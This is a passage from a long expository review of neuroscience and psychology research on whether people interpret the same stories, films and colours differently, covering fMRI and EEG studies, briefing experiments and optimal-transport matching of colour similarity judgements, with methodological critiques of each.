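Han and Bonner plot these correlations but report in the text only that they were significantly above zero. The correlations were largest for the leading dimensions. A significant correlation can still be small, so the finding shows that personal differences exist at many scales, but not that each scale matters much. The method measures what pairs of people share, so the matrix omits any response that only Ana has. Covariance also grows with the strength of a person's signal, so someone with an unusually clear signal will covary more with everybody in every film. The control for intersubject correlation may not fully remove this effect. The researchers tested recurrence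 across films but not across days, so passing states such as drowsiness could have contributed to the result.

The participants had also described each film aloud after watching it. Han and Bonner used a Google language model to turn each description into 512 numbers, then measured how similar the descriptions were. Pairs of participants who shared more brain activity gave more similar descriptions. This held in all four regions, both for dimensions 1 to 10 and for dimensions 11 to 100. When Han and Bonner controlled for intersubject correlation, the link for dimensions 11 to 100 disappeared in early visual cortex but remained in the three higher regions.

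Free recall reflects interpretation more directly than a brain scan alone, but it also reflects memory and habits of speech. Two people may give similar accounts because they understood a quarrel in the same way, or because they both forgot it and left it out.

### What sets listeners apart

Language may have fewer shared dimensions than film. Tuckute (2025) broke down brain responses to sentences into components and found only two that generalised robustly across people. One tracked how hard a sentence was to process, and the other tracked how abstract its meaning was. Together they accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance. The rest may be partly personal, but it could also contain shared structure that the analysis was not sensitive enough to find.

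Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, asked which properties of a story produce responses distinctive to one listener. Forty-five people heard four stories in one scanning session. The researchers aligned the recordings with the shared response model, using 50 features in each small patch of cortex, and then estimated how every voxel responded to the loudness of the speech and to four properties of the words. These properties included concreteness, which is how directly one can experience a word's meaning through the senses ("table" scores high and "idea" scores low), valence, which is how pleasant a word is, and arousal, which is how exciting it is.

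For each property, they correlated a listener's pattern of responses in one story with the same listener's pattern in another, and with other listeners' patterns. The middle column below gives the average difference between the two correlations. The last column shows how often a listener's pattern in a single patch of cortex was enough to identify them among the 45, where chance is 2.2%.

| Property | Similarity to self minus similarity to others | Listeners identified |
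|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.11 | 22.1% |
| Concreteness | 0.09 | 16.5% |
| Word frequency | 0.04 | 8.8% |
| Arousal | 0.02 | 6.6% |
| Valence | −0.002 | 4.4% |

Brain responses to loudness, which has little to do with what a story means, distinguished people best. Responses to valence, the property closest to value, showed no reliable personal pattern. But the valence scores were averages of other people's ratings of single words, so Ana's dislike of a character could recur throughout a story without following those scores.

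Botch and Finn also compared concrete and abstract nouns. They identified 14% of listeners from patterns for concrete nouns and 6.4% from patterns for abstract nouns. Responses to abstract words such as "freedom" varied between stories within the same person as well as between people. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) report in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* that responses become more consistent between people as concepts become more abstract. The two results conflict on how similar people's responses to abstract words are, but neither supports the idea that each person has their own stable meaning for these words.

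### Comparing how people's brains represent concepts

Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, scanned 24 people while they listened to about two hours of stories. For each person, they fitted an encoding model, which predicts the activity of a voxel from features of the words. In simplified form,

$$y_v(t) = \sum_f w_{vf}\,x_f(t) + \varepsilon_v(t)$$

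where *x* says how strongly feature *f* is present at a given moment and *w* is the weight that voxel *v* gives it. A voxel with large weights for features of words such as "mother" and "brother" responds to talk of family. Each voxel is thus a point in a space of meanings, and a whole brain is a cloud of such points.

Samuel Nastase, who also led the guide to intersubject correlation, discusses the comparison in his *Open reviews* (2025). As he understands it, the method treats one person's cloud as a bell-shaped distribution and uses optimal transport to find the way to move it onto the cloud of everyone else's voxels with the least overall movement. A voxel that moves far has unusual tuning. The method does not pair Ana's voxels with Ben's, so differences in fine layout do not affect it. But the distance one voxel moves depends on the whole cloud, and Nastase asks whether this is a problem.

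Individual variability was highest in regions that represent social information. *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* similarly reports that people's responses to film clips vary more in higher-order regions than in the parts of the cortex that process sight and sound. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues suggest that the differences "may reflect cognitive traits unique to each person". Their laboratory's announcement, Gallant Lab's *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025), omits the "may", but the cautious wording is right because the study did not link the differences to behaviour. Nastase calls the paper a milestone and thinks it does not need such a link, but he expects many readers to notice the gap.

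Nastase's question about reliability is more relevant here. He asks how similar a person's weights would be if the researchers estimated them separately from each half of the stories. Without that check, it is hard to know how much of the distance between two people is error, because noisy data would make even identical brains appear to differ. Nastase also points out that the researchers rescaled each voxel's weights by how well the model predicted its activity. If a listener dozed through a story, the model would probably predict her brain activity less accurately. Her weights would then be smaller, which could make her concepts look unusual.

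### Predicting each reader's EEG from a language model

Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, tested whether a language model's internal activity predicts one person's brain responses better than another's. They used recordings of 30 people reading sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews while researchers tracked their eye movements and EEG. They ran the same sentences through Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reduced its internal activity for each word to 50 numbers, *x(w)*. They then fitted a linear map for each reader *i*, and one map for all readers pooled:

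$$\hat{y}_i(w) = x(w)^{\top}\beta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{pop}}(w) = x(w)^{\top}\beta_{\text{pop}} + b_{\text{pop}}$$

The personal maps' predictions of high-gamma power (the strength of EEG oscillations between 40 and 49.5 Hz) had an average correlation of 0.183 with the real values, compared with 0.020 for the pooled map. A correlation of 0.183 corresponds to only about 3% of the variance, but single-word EEG is so noisy that a high correlation would be surprising.

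The pooled map was at a disadvantage unrelated to how people read. It had one intercept, *b*, for all 30 readers, and the paper describes no step that puts their signals on a common scale. Suppose Ana's gamma power runs from 1 to 3 and Ben's from 10 to 30, perhaps because their skulls differ in thickness. The pooled map has to fit both with the same baseline, and Ben's larger values dominate the fit. A personal map avoids both problems because it is fitted to only one reader.

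One of the paper's checks suggests that this mattered. Subramanian and colleagues used regression to remove the effects of word length, word frequency, sentence position and predictability from each reader's signal separately. This normally also removes each reader's average. The personal maps then scored 0.169 and the pooled map 0.057, which reduced the personal maps' advantage from ninefold to threefold. The word properties had explained less than 1% of the variance in the EEG, so the pooled map probably improved because the readers now had a common baseline. The regression would not remove differences in scale between readers.

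As a control, the researchers predicted how many times each reader's eyes stopped on a word. The personal maps scored 0.234 and the pooled map 0.231, which the researchers take as evidence that the personal maps' advantage for EEG is real. But a count of stops means the same thing for every reader, so this control cannot rule out an effect of baseline and scale. A more convincing control replaced the language model's activity with random numbers for each word. The personal maps' score for high-gamma power fell to 0.010, so the maps do depend on information about the words.

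The paper also describes the personal maps as stable over time and specific to each reader, but those tests used pupil size, not EEG. Maps fitted to the two halves of a single reading session had a cosine similarity of 0.824, where 1 means the same direction. One reader's map predicted another reader's pupil size with an average correlation of 0.143, compared with 0.369 for the reader's own map. The 0.369 is higher than the 0.261 that personal maps achieved on held-out sentences, which suggests that the researchers tested each map partly on the data used to fit it. The paper notes that pupil size depends on age and arousal. A reader who tires at the same rate as everyone else, but whose pupils shrink more, could have a distinctive map without interpreting any sentence differently.

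All three authors work for Kubo Technologies, and the paper presents its findings as a basis for adapting language models to people who wear consumer EEG devices. The data support a narrower claim, that a reader's EEG has a small, person-specific relation to the words, which a map pooled across readers misses. The paper does not test whether that relation lasts until the next day.

### Recognisable brains without different interpretations

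A person's anatomy can make their recordings look as if their brain functions distinctively. Researchers often project fMRI data onto a mesh that follows the folds of the cortex. Jeganathan, Koussis and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging* that the points of a common mesh lie about 1 mm apart in the grooves and up to 3 mm apart on the ridges. Smoothing the data therefore makes neighbouring points more alike in the grooves, so the correlations between neighbours follow the pattern of each person's folds.

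They generated two "scans" of random noise on the cortical surface of each of 20 people and tried to match each person's scans by these fine-scale correlations. They succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The effect disappeared when they averaged over larger patches of cortex or ignored pairs of points less than 5 mm apart. Real scans could still be identified without those pairs, so brain activity itself does carry personal information. Han and Bonner, and Botch and Finn, used voxels instead of a surface mesh, so this artefact does not directly explain their results.

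Real brain activity can also be distinctive when there is nothing to interpret. Functional connectivity measures which brain regions' activity rises and falls together. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* found that connectivity was about equally reliable in most regions whether people watched films or rested. Films made individuals easier to identify in 15% of regions. They also improved reliability in the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people's minds. This region lies within the area where Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues found high variability between listeners.

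Eye movements are a harder case. *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations* (Borovska and de Haas, 2024) used hyperalignment to compare brain activity in people who had viewed the same images. Activity in primary visual cortex differed more between people who looked at different places, and activity in inferior temporal cortex differed more between people whose eyes were drawn to different kinds of content. If Ana looks at faces and Ben reads the signs behind them, their brains receive different input from the same scene. They may then interpret the scene differently, but their brain activity would differ even if they interpreted it the same way.

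### Differences tied to what people report

Some studies measure differences in what people think or expect, then look for matching differences in their brains. Engeser, Schmitt and Kaiser (2026), in *Idiosyncrasies in Internal Models Predict Individual Differences in Spatiotemporal Neural Processing*, asked people to draw the most typical version of scenes such as a kitchen. The researchers used software to turn the drawings into realistic images, which minimized differences in drawing skill and let them measure how similar people's expectations were. People with more similar expectations had more similar fMRI responses to real scenes in parts of visual and prefrontal cortex. Their EEG responses were also more alike from about 400 milliseconds after a scene appeared, well after the first visual signals reach the cortex. Expectations plausibly shape interpretations, though the two are distinct.

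*Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* collected lists of words from listeners for individual phrases of a story. Some pairs of listeners produced strikingly similar lists, while many others differed, with a continuous range in between. The study links these personal meanings to activity in the inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas.

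The evidence on lasting differences and the evidence on interpretation mostly come from different experiments:

| Study | Longest interval tested | Link to what people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Charest and colleagues | Two separate days | Each person's own similarity judgements |
| Colón and Rogers | Several weeks | None |
| Han and Bonner | Different films | Similarity of free recall |
| Botch and Finn | Different stories in one session | None |
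| Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues | Not established | None |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Two halves of one session, for pupil size | None |

Only Charest and colleagues both scanned people again on another day and linked the personal part of the brain response to each person's own judgements. These similarity judgements don't show whether Ana puts the teapot beside the armchair because of how they look, what they remind her of, or how fond she is of both.

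## Experiments that change the interpretation and keep the stimulus

When Ana's brain responds differently from Ben's to the same story, the cause may be her interpretation, her anatomy or how alert she is. Researchers can separate these causes by randomly assigning people to groups and telling each group something that leads to a different interpretation. Anatomy and temperament should then roughly balance out, so a reliable difference between the groups has to come from what the researchers told them.

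### One phone call with two explanations

In J. D. Salinger's story "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", Arthur comes home from a party without his wife, Joanie, and phones his friend Lee to say he is worried about her. A woman is lying next to Lee, and Salinger leaves her identity open. In *Same Story, Different Story*, Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony (2017) played a shortened version of about eleven and a half minutes to 40 people in an fMRI scanner. Half had first read a few lines saying that the woman was Joanie and that she and Lee had been having an affair for over a year. The other half had read that she was Lee's girlfriend, Rose, and that Arthur was paranoid.

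The two groups followed the plot equally well, answering about 94% of the factual questions correctly. Another 12 questions, such as why Lee didn't want Arthur to come over, had answers that depended on the briefing. The affair group chose answers that fitted its briefing 81% of the time, and the paranoia group 74%.

For each voxel, the researchers averaged the signal over the listeners in each group and measured the distance between the two averages:

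$$D = \sqrt{\sum_t \big(c(t) - p(t)\big)^2}$$

Here *c(t)* is the affair group's average at time *t* and *p(t)* is the paranoia group's. Shuffling the listeners between groups 100,000 times showed how large *D* would be by chance. The observed *D* was reliably larger than that in 2,009 voxels. Many of these were in the default mode network, a set of regions active when people remember, imagine, follow stories or think about other minds. Others were in language areas, the hippocampus and the premotor cortex. The auditory cortex showed no systematic difference, as one would expect if both groups heard the same sounds and differed only in how they interpreted them.

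The researchers also tried to identify which briefing a single listener had read. They set aside one person from each group, averaged the responses of the remaining 19 in each, and assigned each of the two people to the group with the closer average. This worked better than chance in 1,446 of the 2,009 voxels, with accuracies from 66% to 88%. Accuracy would probably be lower for new listeners, because the researchers had chosen these voxels for how well they separated the two groups in the same 40 people.

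A general difference in mood could also separate the groups, since an affair may be more exciting to listen to than a paranoid husband. To test this, five raters judged how differently the two groups would understand each of 179 short segments. In 785 of the voxels, the groups' responses diverged more in segments where the raters expected a larger difference in the beliefs listeners attributed to the characters. The same was true of the characters' emotions in 968 voxels, and of their intentions in none. The correlations averaged just over 0.2. A constant difference in mood is hard to reconcile with divergence that varied by segment, although the ratings were predictions about the listeners and not their own reports.

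### Common brain states at different times

Chen, Zada and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these recordings in *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension*, keeping 19 people per group. They averaged the activity within each of 17 brain networks and fitted hidden Markov models. These models treat a recording as a sequence of states, each with its own typical pattern of activity, and estimate when a listener moves from one state to another. They fitted models with 2 to 20 states to each group separately and to mixtures of the two groups, then sorted the resulting states by similarity.

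Two of the four main kinds of state appeared in the models of both groups. They involved auditory, language and default mode networks, which suggests ordinary story comprehension. The third came mostly from models of the affair group and the fourth from models of the paranoia group. Both involved networks for attention and control.

When Chen and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, both groups entered all four kinds of state, so neither group had a state of its own. The affair group spent 62% of the story in the first shared state, compared with 54% for the paranoia group. That state comes from a model with only two states, so the paranoia group spent more time in the other one (46% compared with 38%), even though that other state came mostly from the affair group's models. For three of the four kinds, the groups differed more in their timing than random groupings of the same listeners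 usually did.

The two groups therefore shared a set of possible states but were in them at different moments. Some of the overlap may come from the coarse measurement, because averaging over a whole network hides any fine pattern within it. Two listeners could be in the same state by this measure while holding opposite views of Joanie.

Chen and colleagues also gave the briefings to 122 new listeners online, who pressed a key whenever they heard evidence for the version they had read. When Arthur was speaking, the odds of a key press rose about eightfold in the paranoia group but hardly changed in the affair group. The effects on brain states were much smaller. However, the online groups were looking for different things, so the instructions produced part of the gap.

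### Learning the twist afterwards

People can also be briefed after the event. In *The Sixth Sense*, a psychologist treats a boy who sees ghosts, and the ending reveals that the psychologist has been a ghost himself. In *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated*, Zadbood, Nastase and colleagues (2022) showed an hour-long cut of the film to three groups, then played the opening seconds of 18 scenes and asked people in the scanner to describe what happened next. Raters scored each description from 1 (the psychologist is purely a living doctor) to 5 (purely a ghost).

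| Group | People | When they learned the twist | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twist | 20 | Never | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Twist | 19 | At the end | 3.16 | 1.03 |
| Spoiled | 18 | Near the beginning | 2.72 | 0.74 |

The main analysis used seven scenes whose meaning the twist changes most. The spoiled group knew the twist from the start, but the twist group still believed that the doctor was alive while watching these scenes. During viewing, the twist group's activity patterns in parts of the default mode network were closer to the no-twist group's than to the spoiled group's. When the twist group recalled the scenes after learning the twist, its patterns were closer to the spoiled group's in three regions, including the right precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain.

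The twist did not fully replace the old interpretation. If it had, the twist group's recall should have resembled the spoiled group's viewing more than its own viewing. Zadbood and colleagues found only weak signs of this, which did not survive correction for the number of regions tested. Most people in the twist group described both what they had first thought and what they now knew.

The comparison between groups has two limitations. Volunteers who already knew something about the twist could join only the spoiled group, so assignment was not fully random. People also use different words to talk about a ghost than to talk about a doctor, so some of the similarity during recall may come from what they were saying aloud.

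*Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features* (Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn, 2026) avoided both problems by comparing each listener with themselves. Thirty-six people heard the same audio story twice in a row. It begins as a conversation between a grumpy man shopping for a dress and a pushy shopkeeper. Halfway through, listeners learn that the man is trying to survive an apocalypse and that the shopkeeper is a robot working against him. On the second hearing, they understand the first half differently but the second half in much the same way.

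For each moment, the researchers correlated a person's pattern of activity on the first hearing with the pattern on the second. The patterns changed more in the half before the twist than in the half after it. The difference in correlation averaged only about 0.01 across the cortex. It was clearest in regions such as the hippocampus and the temporoparietal junction, and the primary auditory cortex showed no significant change. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because a listener whose mind wandered increasingly during the second hearing would show the larger change at the end. The researchers also checked recordings of people who had listened more than once to a story without a twist, and found few regions where the match between hearings drifted steadily over time.

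This result makes it harder to measure stability by repeating a stimulus. A researcher who treated the second hearing as a simple repeat would count the change as response noise, even though it has a known cause and many listeners changed in the same way.

### Interpretations that people reach on their own

Outside a laboratory, Ana and Ben would interpret a story without being briefed first. In *Shared understanding of narratives is correlated with shared neural responses*, Nguyen, Vanderwal and Hasson (2019) scanned 36 people watching a seven-minute animation in which geometric shapes act out a story about a child's dreams. Some viewers took a small circle for a ball, and others for a pet. Afterwards, everyone described the film in their own words, and software measured how similar each pair of descriptions was.

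Pairs who gave more similar descriptions also had more similar brain activity over time in several default mode regions. The researchers had 18 other people listen to a narration of the same story, timed to match the film. In some of these regions, viewers whose descriptions resembled the listeners' had brain activity more like theirs, even though one group saw moving triangles and the other heard speech. In a search of the whole brain, the half of the viewers whose descriptions were closest to the listeners' also had brain activity closer to theirs than the other half did, in areas such as the angular gyrus. But when the researchers compared every viewer with every listener, no voxel showed a statistically significant effect.

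Memory could also explain the result, as in Han and Bonner's study of free recall. Viewers mentioned 14 of the film's 22 events on average, and some mentioned far fewer. If Ben dozes through half of the film, his description and his brain activity will both differ from everyone else's, however he interpreted the circle. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect memory. They also found that people with similar descriptions had more similar activity in visual areas, perhaps because they looked at the same parts of the screen.

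*Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* relied less on memory for the plot. Sixteen women listened to an eight-minute story about a day in a woman's life. They then saw its text in 128 short pieces and had up to 30 seconds per piece to list words for what had come to mind when they first heard it. With the text in front of them, they didn't have to remember the events, but they still had to remember their own thoughts.

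The researchers also compared word lists from one half of the story with brain activity from the other half. Pairs of women with similar lists for the first half had similar activity in the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, during the second half. This suggests that whatever made two women alike lasted for at least a few minutes. In the reverse comparison, the similarity appeared in different regions, in the temporal and frontal lobes, so the result is not very secure. Five of the women had also read the story in the scanner before hearing it, which could have made their word lists and brain activity more alike.

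Newer work shows that making choices in a story changes how similarly people remember it. In *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory*, some people made choices for the characters in a romance, while others just read it. Parts of the story were identical for everyone because all the choices there secretly led to the same events. On those parts, the correlation between people in which events they remembered was 0.25 for passive readers and 0.14 for those who had chosen freely. Content also affects how similar people's responses are. In *Resilience-related neural similarity during naturalistic movie watching*, a study of 218 people, the average correlation between viewers' brain activity was 0.19 for a neutral film and 0.29 for a negative one. A figure for how much people share would therefore mean little without a description of what they read or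 watched and what they were doing.

### Suspicious listeners

Finn, Corlett and colleagues (2018), in *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity*, asked whether a personality trait can change how people interpret a story, as a briefing can. Twenty-two healthy people completed a questionnaire on paranoid thoughts hidden among other tasks. About a week later, they listened in the scanner to a 22-minute story about a doctor in a remote village, where some of the characters might be plotting something.

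The researchers split the listeners into two groups of 11 at the middle score. In the left temporal pole, the precuneus and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the high scorers' activity rose and fell together more than the low scorers' did. A person's rank on the questionnaire correlated at 0.71 with how closely their activity in the temporal pole matched other people's, and at 0.63 in the prefrontal region. Both correlations are probably inflated, because the researchers calculated them in regions that had already shown a difference between the groups. The groups were also close together, with low scorers at 18 points or fewer and high scorers at 19 or more on a scale from 16 to 80.

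In most of these regions, high scorers responded similarly to one another, while low scorers did not respond like anyone in particular. Knowing that someone is suspicious by nature might therefore help to predict their response, but knowing that they are not would help little.

Scores on the paranoia questionnaire also had almost no correlation with how suspicious (0.11) or paranoid (−0.02) listeners said they felt after the story. Finn and colleagues did find that the kinds of words people used when retelling the story accounted for 72% of the variation in paranoia scores. But the analysis used 67 categories of words from only 22 people, so a close fit can easily arise by chance.

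Larger studies support a general link between personality and brain responses. *Personality similarity predicts synchronous neural responses in fMRI and EEG data* found this link in fMRI data from 66 people and EEG data from 225. The 66 people form 2,145 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each person belongs to 65 of them.

### Telling a passing state from a lasting trait

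A few lines of text changed how people understood the whole of Salinger's story. So some of what looks like a personal response must be a temporary state, produced by what the person has just read, heard or done.

Repeating the measurement will identify differences caused by a passing mood, but not those caused by what people know. If Yeshurun and colleagues had invited their listeners back a month later, most of the affair group would probably have remembered that the woman was Joanie and given the same answers. Their difference from the paranoia group would have recurred, as a person-specific component should, even though it came from the group the researchers had assigned them to. A better test is to give everyone the same new information and see which differences remain. If Ana and Ben then agree, they had differed in what they knew. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to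 be their temperament, their values, or older experiences that the new information doesn't address.

Finn and colleagues measured paranoia a week before the scan, so the story could not have caused it. But they recorded each listener's response to the story only once, so the study links that response to a trait without showing that the response is stable.

### How much agreement a record of context could restore

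The answers to the Salinger questions allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each question offered two answers, that listeners answered independently, and that every question was equally easy to sway. If a fraction *q* of a group chooses the answer that fits its briefing, two members of the group agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Two listeners from the affair group, with *q* at 0.81, would agree about 69% of the time. The figure is about 61% for the paranoia group and 35% for two people from different groups. Someone who pooled all 40 listeners without knowing about the briefings would find that two of them agreed about 50% of the time, the rate expected if they had answered at random. Someone who knew which briefing each listener had read would see two moderately consistent readings, with agreement within groups averaging about 65%, but more than a third of those comparisons would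 still end in disagreement. Because nobody answered the questions twice, we can't tell how much of that disagreement is lasting personal judgement and how much is carelessness.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary data. Yeshurun and colleagues chose an unusually ambiguous story and wrote the briefings to settle its main ambiguity, so one fact explained a great deal. Ben's reaction to a joke may depend on a former boss, a bad week and the other jokes he has heard over forty years, and no form could collect all of that. It is more realistic to record the instructions people received and what they saw just beforehand.

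Full context would still leave disagreements over value, such as whether Joanie deserves any sympathy. New information can even give people something further to differ over. In the film study, scores varied much more among those who learned the twist than among those who never did, since people differed in how far they let it change their account. (The group that never learned it also had scores close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room to vary.)

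The Salinger results come from one set of 40 recordings, made with one story, so the reanalysis is not an independent replication. Groups of twenty people can reveal a difference between two averages, but give only a rough idea of how strongly a briefing affects any particular listener. A single story also cannot show how much context matters for stories in general, however many people hear it. To measure how much context, lasting personality and noise each contribute, researchers would have to give the same people different briefings for many stories and bring them back weeks later, which none of these experiments did.

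## Similarity judgements about colours and word meanings

A story is too complicated for researchers to list everything Ana and Ben might take from it, but colours and single nouns are simpler. Researchers can ask people how similar each one is to many others, and use the answers to place it relative to them. People judge colours mostly by appearance and nouns mostly by meaning.

### The inverted spectrum

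Ana and Ben both call tomatoes red and grass green. But tomatoes might look to Ben the way grass looks to Ana, and vice versa. Ben learned the word "red" from people who pointed at red things, so he would use it correctly either way. Philosophers call this possibility the inverted spectrum, and Locke raised an early version of it.

Questions about similarity can detect some inversions that colour names cannot. Suppose Ben's experience swaps red and green but leaves orange unchanged. Ana finds a tomato and an orange fairly similar in colour. The tomato looks green to Ben, so he should say the two look very different.

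A rotation of the whole set of colours would be harder to detect, because it could leave every distance unchanged. This is possible only if the colours are arranged regularly, such as evenly around a circle. In an irregular arrangement, any reshuffling would change some of the distances. Even then, Ben could have experiences that Ana has never had, arranged in the same pattern as hers, and no question about similarity would reveal it.

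Most comparisons of similarity judgements match one person's red with another's from the start, which assumes part of what the inverted spectrum thought experiment puts in doubt. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, hid the colour labels and tested whether the colours could be matched using only the pattern of judged similarities between them.

### Matching colours by their distances alone

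Their method is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It starts with two tables of distances between colours, *D* for one group of people and *D′* for another, and looks for a third table, Γ, that links them. The entry Γ*ᵢₖ* gives the strength of the link between colour *i* in the first group and colour *k* in the second. The method chooses the links that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_k \Gamma_{ik}=\sum_i \Gamma_{ik}=\frac{1}{n}$$

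Each term compares the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group with the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other. The difference counts only if Γ links *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*. The constraints give each of the *n* colours the same total weight, so the method can't link every colour to the same one.

Suppose that for both Ana and Ben, the distance between red and orange is 2, between orange and blue 6, and between red and blue 7. Pairing each colour with itself gives a mismatch of 0. Swapping orange and blue gives a mismatch of 11.1, because it matches a distance of 2 with a distance of 7. Swapping red and orange gives a mismatch of only 0.44, because the two are almost equally far from blue. A little noise in the ratings could therefore lead the method to match Ana's red with Ben's orange, but it would take much more noise to match her orange with his blue. If red and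 orange were exactly the same distance from blue, the method could not distinguish them.

With 93 colours there are far too many pairings to check one by one, and a search that improves the links step by step can get stuck on a poor solution. Kawakita and colleagues added a term that favours spreading the weight over several links, which makes the search easier. They ran it 200 times from random starting points, varied the strength of the added term, and kept the solution with the lowest cost. A Procrustes rotation then brought the two sets of colours together. Only at the end did they use the labels, to count how often a colour's strongest link led to the same colour in the other group. (Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried the same kind of matching on brain recordings, where their rotation worked better.)

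### Which groups of viewers match

The participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated on an eight-point scale how different the discs looked. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks or whose two ratings of the same pairs correlated below 0.5. They also tested people who reported colour blindness to check that they had it. This left 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had difficulty with red and green.

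The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Viewers with typical colour vision rated only 162 pairs each and colour-blind viewers 81, so the researchers had to combine ratings from different people. They drew groups of 128 people, took 75 ratings from each, and found the positions for the 93 colours that best fitted the combined ratings. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison.

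| Groups compared | Same colour is the first choice | Same colour is in the first five | Correlation of distances, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | |

When two typical groups failed to match a colour exactly, the right answer was nearly always among the next few choices. Typical and colour-blind groups matched barely better than chance, even though their distances correlated at 0.66. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, Kawakita and colleagues found that matching could be nearly perfect or no better than chance, depending on where the two structures differed. The typical and colour-blind groups probably failed to match because of reds and greens, which lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart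 for the typical ones. Noise is an unlikely cause because the colour-blind groups matched one another well.

However, colour-blind and typical viewers did slightly different tasks. Colour-blind viewers answered on a scale from −4 to +4 without a zero, while typical viewers used 0 to 7, and the discs appeared in different positions for the two groups. A sign change in the middle of the scale might lead people to spread their ratings differently, so some of the mismatch could come from the task.

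The larger limitation is that Kawakita and colleagues never matched one individual with another. If a third of typical viewers had an unusual arrangement of colours, two random groups of 128 would each contain about 43 of them, and the groups' combined structures would still match. The colour-blind groups show that groups can match even when their members differ. Their members varied in how severe their colour blindness was, yet these groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did.

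Groups of 64 or fewer did not reliably match, and the researchers estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, or about eight hours of work at the pace of the original experiment. In an announcement from the University of Tokyo, Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, acknowledged that "we could not say anything about individual differences". *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, a theoretical paper, proposes using the same method to compare individuals, and predicts that the learned part of each person's structure will be specific to that person.

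### Personal colour spaces and noise

Smaller personal datasets can still show whether people differ. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colours, three at a time, and placed the colours in a separate three-dimensional space for each person. A person's own space predicted their answers to held-out comparisons better than other people's spaces did, and better than CIELAB, a standard colour space designed to match perceived differences. The personal spaces fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and the other with more gradual transitions.

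These results are compatible with the matching groups, because two groups with the same mix of both clusters would have similar averages. But the conference abstract gives no sample size and no measure of how much better the personal spaces predicted, so the differences could be reliable but small. They may also come from how people did the task rather than how the colours looked to them, since someone who silently names the colours and compares the names would produce sharper categories than someone who goes by looks alone.

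*Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) showed that unreliable answers can create apparent differences between people. Bosten and Franklin reanalysed a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues had found that children's colour judgements were much like adults' but changed subtly with age. They simulated children by adding noise to real adults' ratings. A simulated three-year-old gave random answers to 20% of the pairs and a twelve-year-old to 5%, with some extra variation. The simulated children reproduced all of the age trends.

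Averaging over more children would not have removed the effect of random answers, because the ratings ran only from 1 to 4. Suppose adults always give a certain pair a 1. A child who sees the pair the same way but answers at random a fifth of the time will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5, or 1.3. At the bottom of the scale, mistakes can only push a rating up, so a group that makes more mistakes looks like one that sees the colours differently.

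This explanation does not work for Zimnicki and Rogers' result. If everyone shared the same colour space and differed only in noise, Ana's other answers would, on average, predict her held-out answers no better than Ben's answers would. Testing predictions within and between people is therefore safer than comparing averages.

### What a matching structure shows about experience

Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and they don't claim that typical viewers experience red in the same way. They also warn that similarity ratings capture only part of an experience and may include knowledge about colours as well as how the colours look.

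Matching people's similarity judgements is not enough to show that a language model sees colour. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same 93 colours as text codes and asked it to rate their similarity. Its ratings matched those of the typical viewers for 91.4% of the colours, compared with 11.8% for the older GPT-3.5, but the researchers did not conclude that GPT-4 sees colour. GPT-4 was probably not just calculating distances in a standard colour space, because the LAB space matched only 4.3% of the colours, despite a correlation of 0.71 with the human distances. GPT-4's score was higher than the 51% for two groups of people because the researchers used everyone's ratings and a complete set from the model, which reduced noise.

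The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also uses language models to argue that a matching structure does not imply a matching experience. The researchers agree, but they also conjecture that people whose structures do not match exactly must have different experiences. Allen argues that a difference in one colour affects all the others. If red looks different to Ben than to Ana, then his blue, green and yellow all stand in different relations to red. If relations define colour experiences, he sees every colour differently from Ana.

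Taken strictly, this would mean that almost no two people share any colour experience, since small differences between eyes are common. One could reply that experiences can be more or less alike, and measure how much they differ by the mismatch that remains under the best match. But this means giving up the idea of an exact match, and one would still have to decide how large a difference matters.

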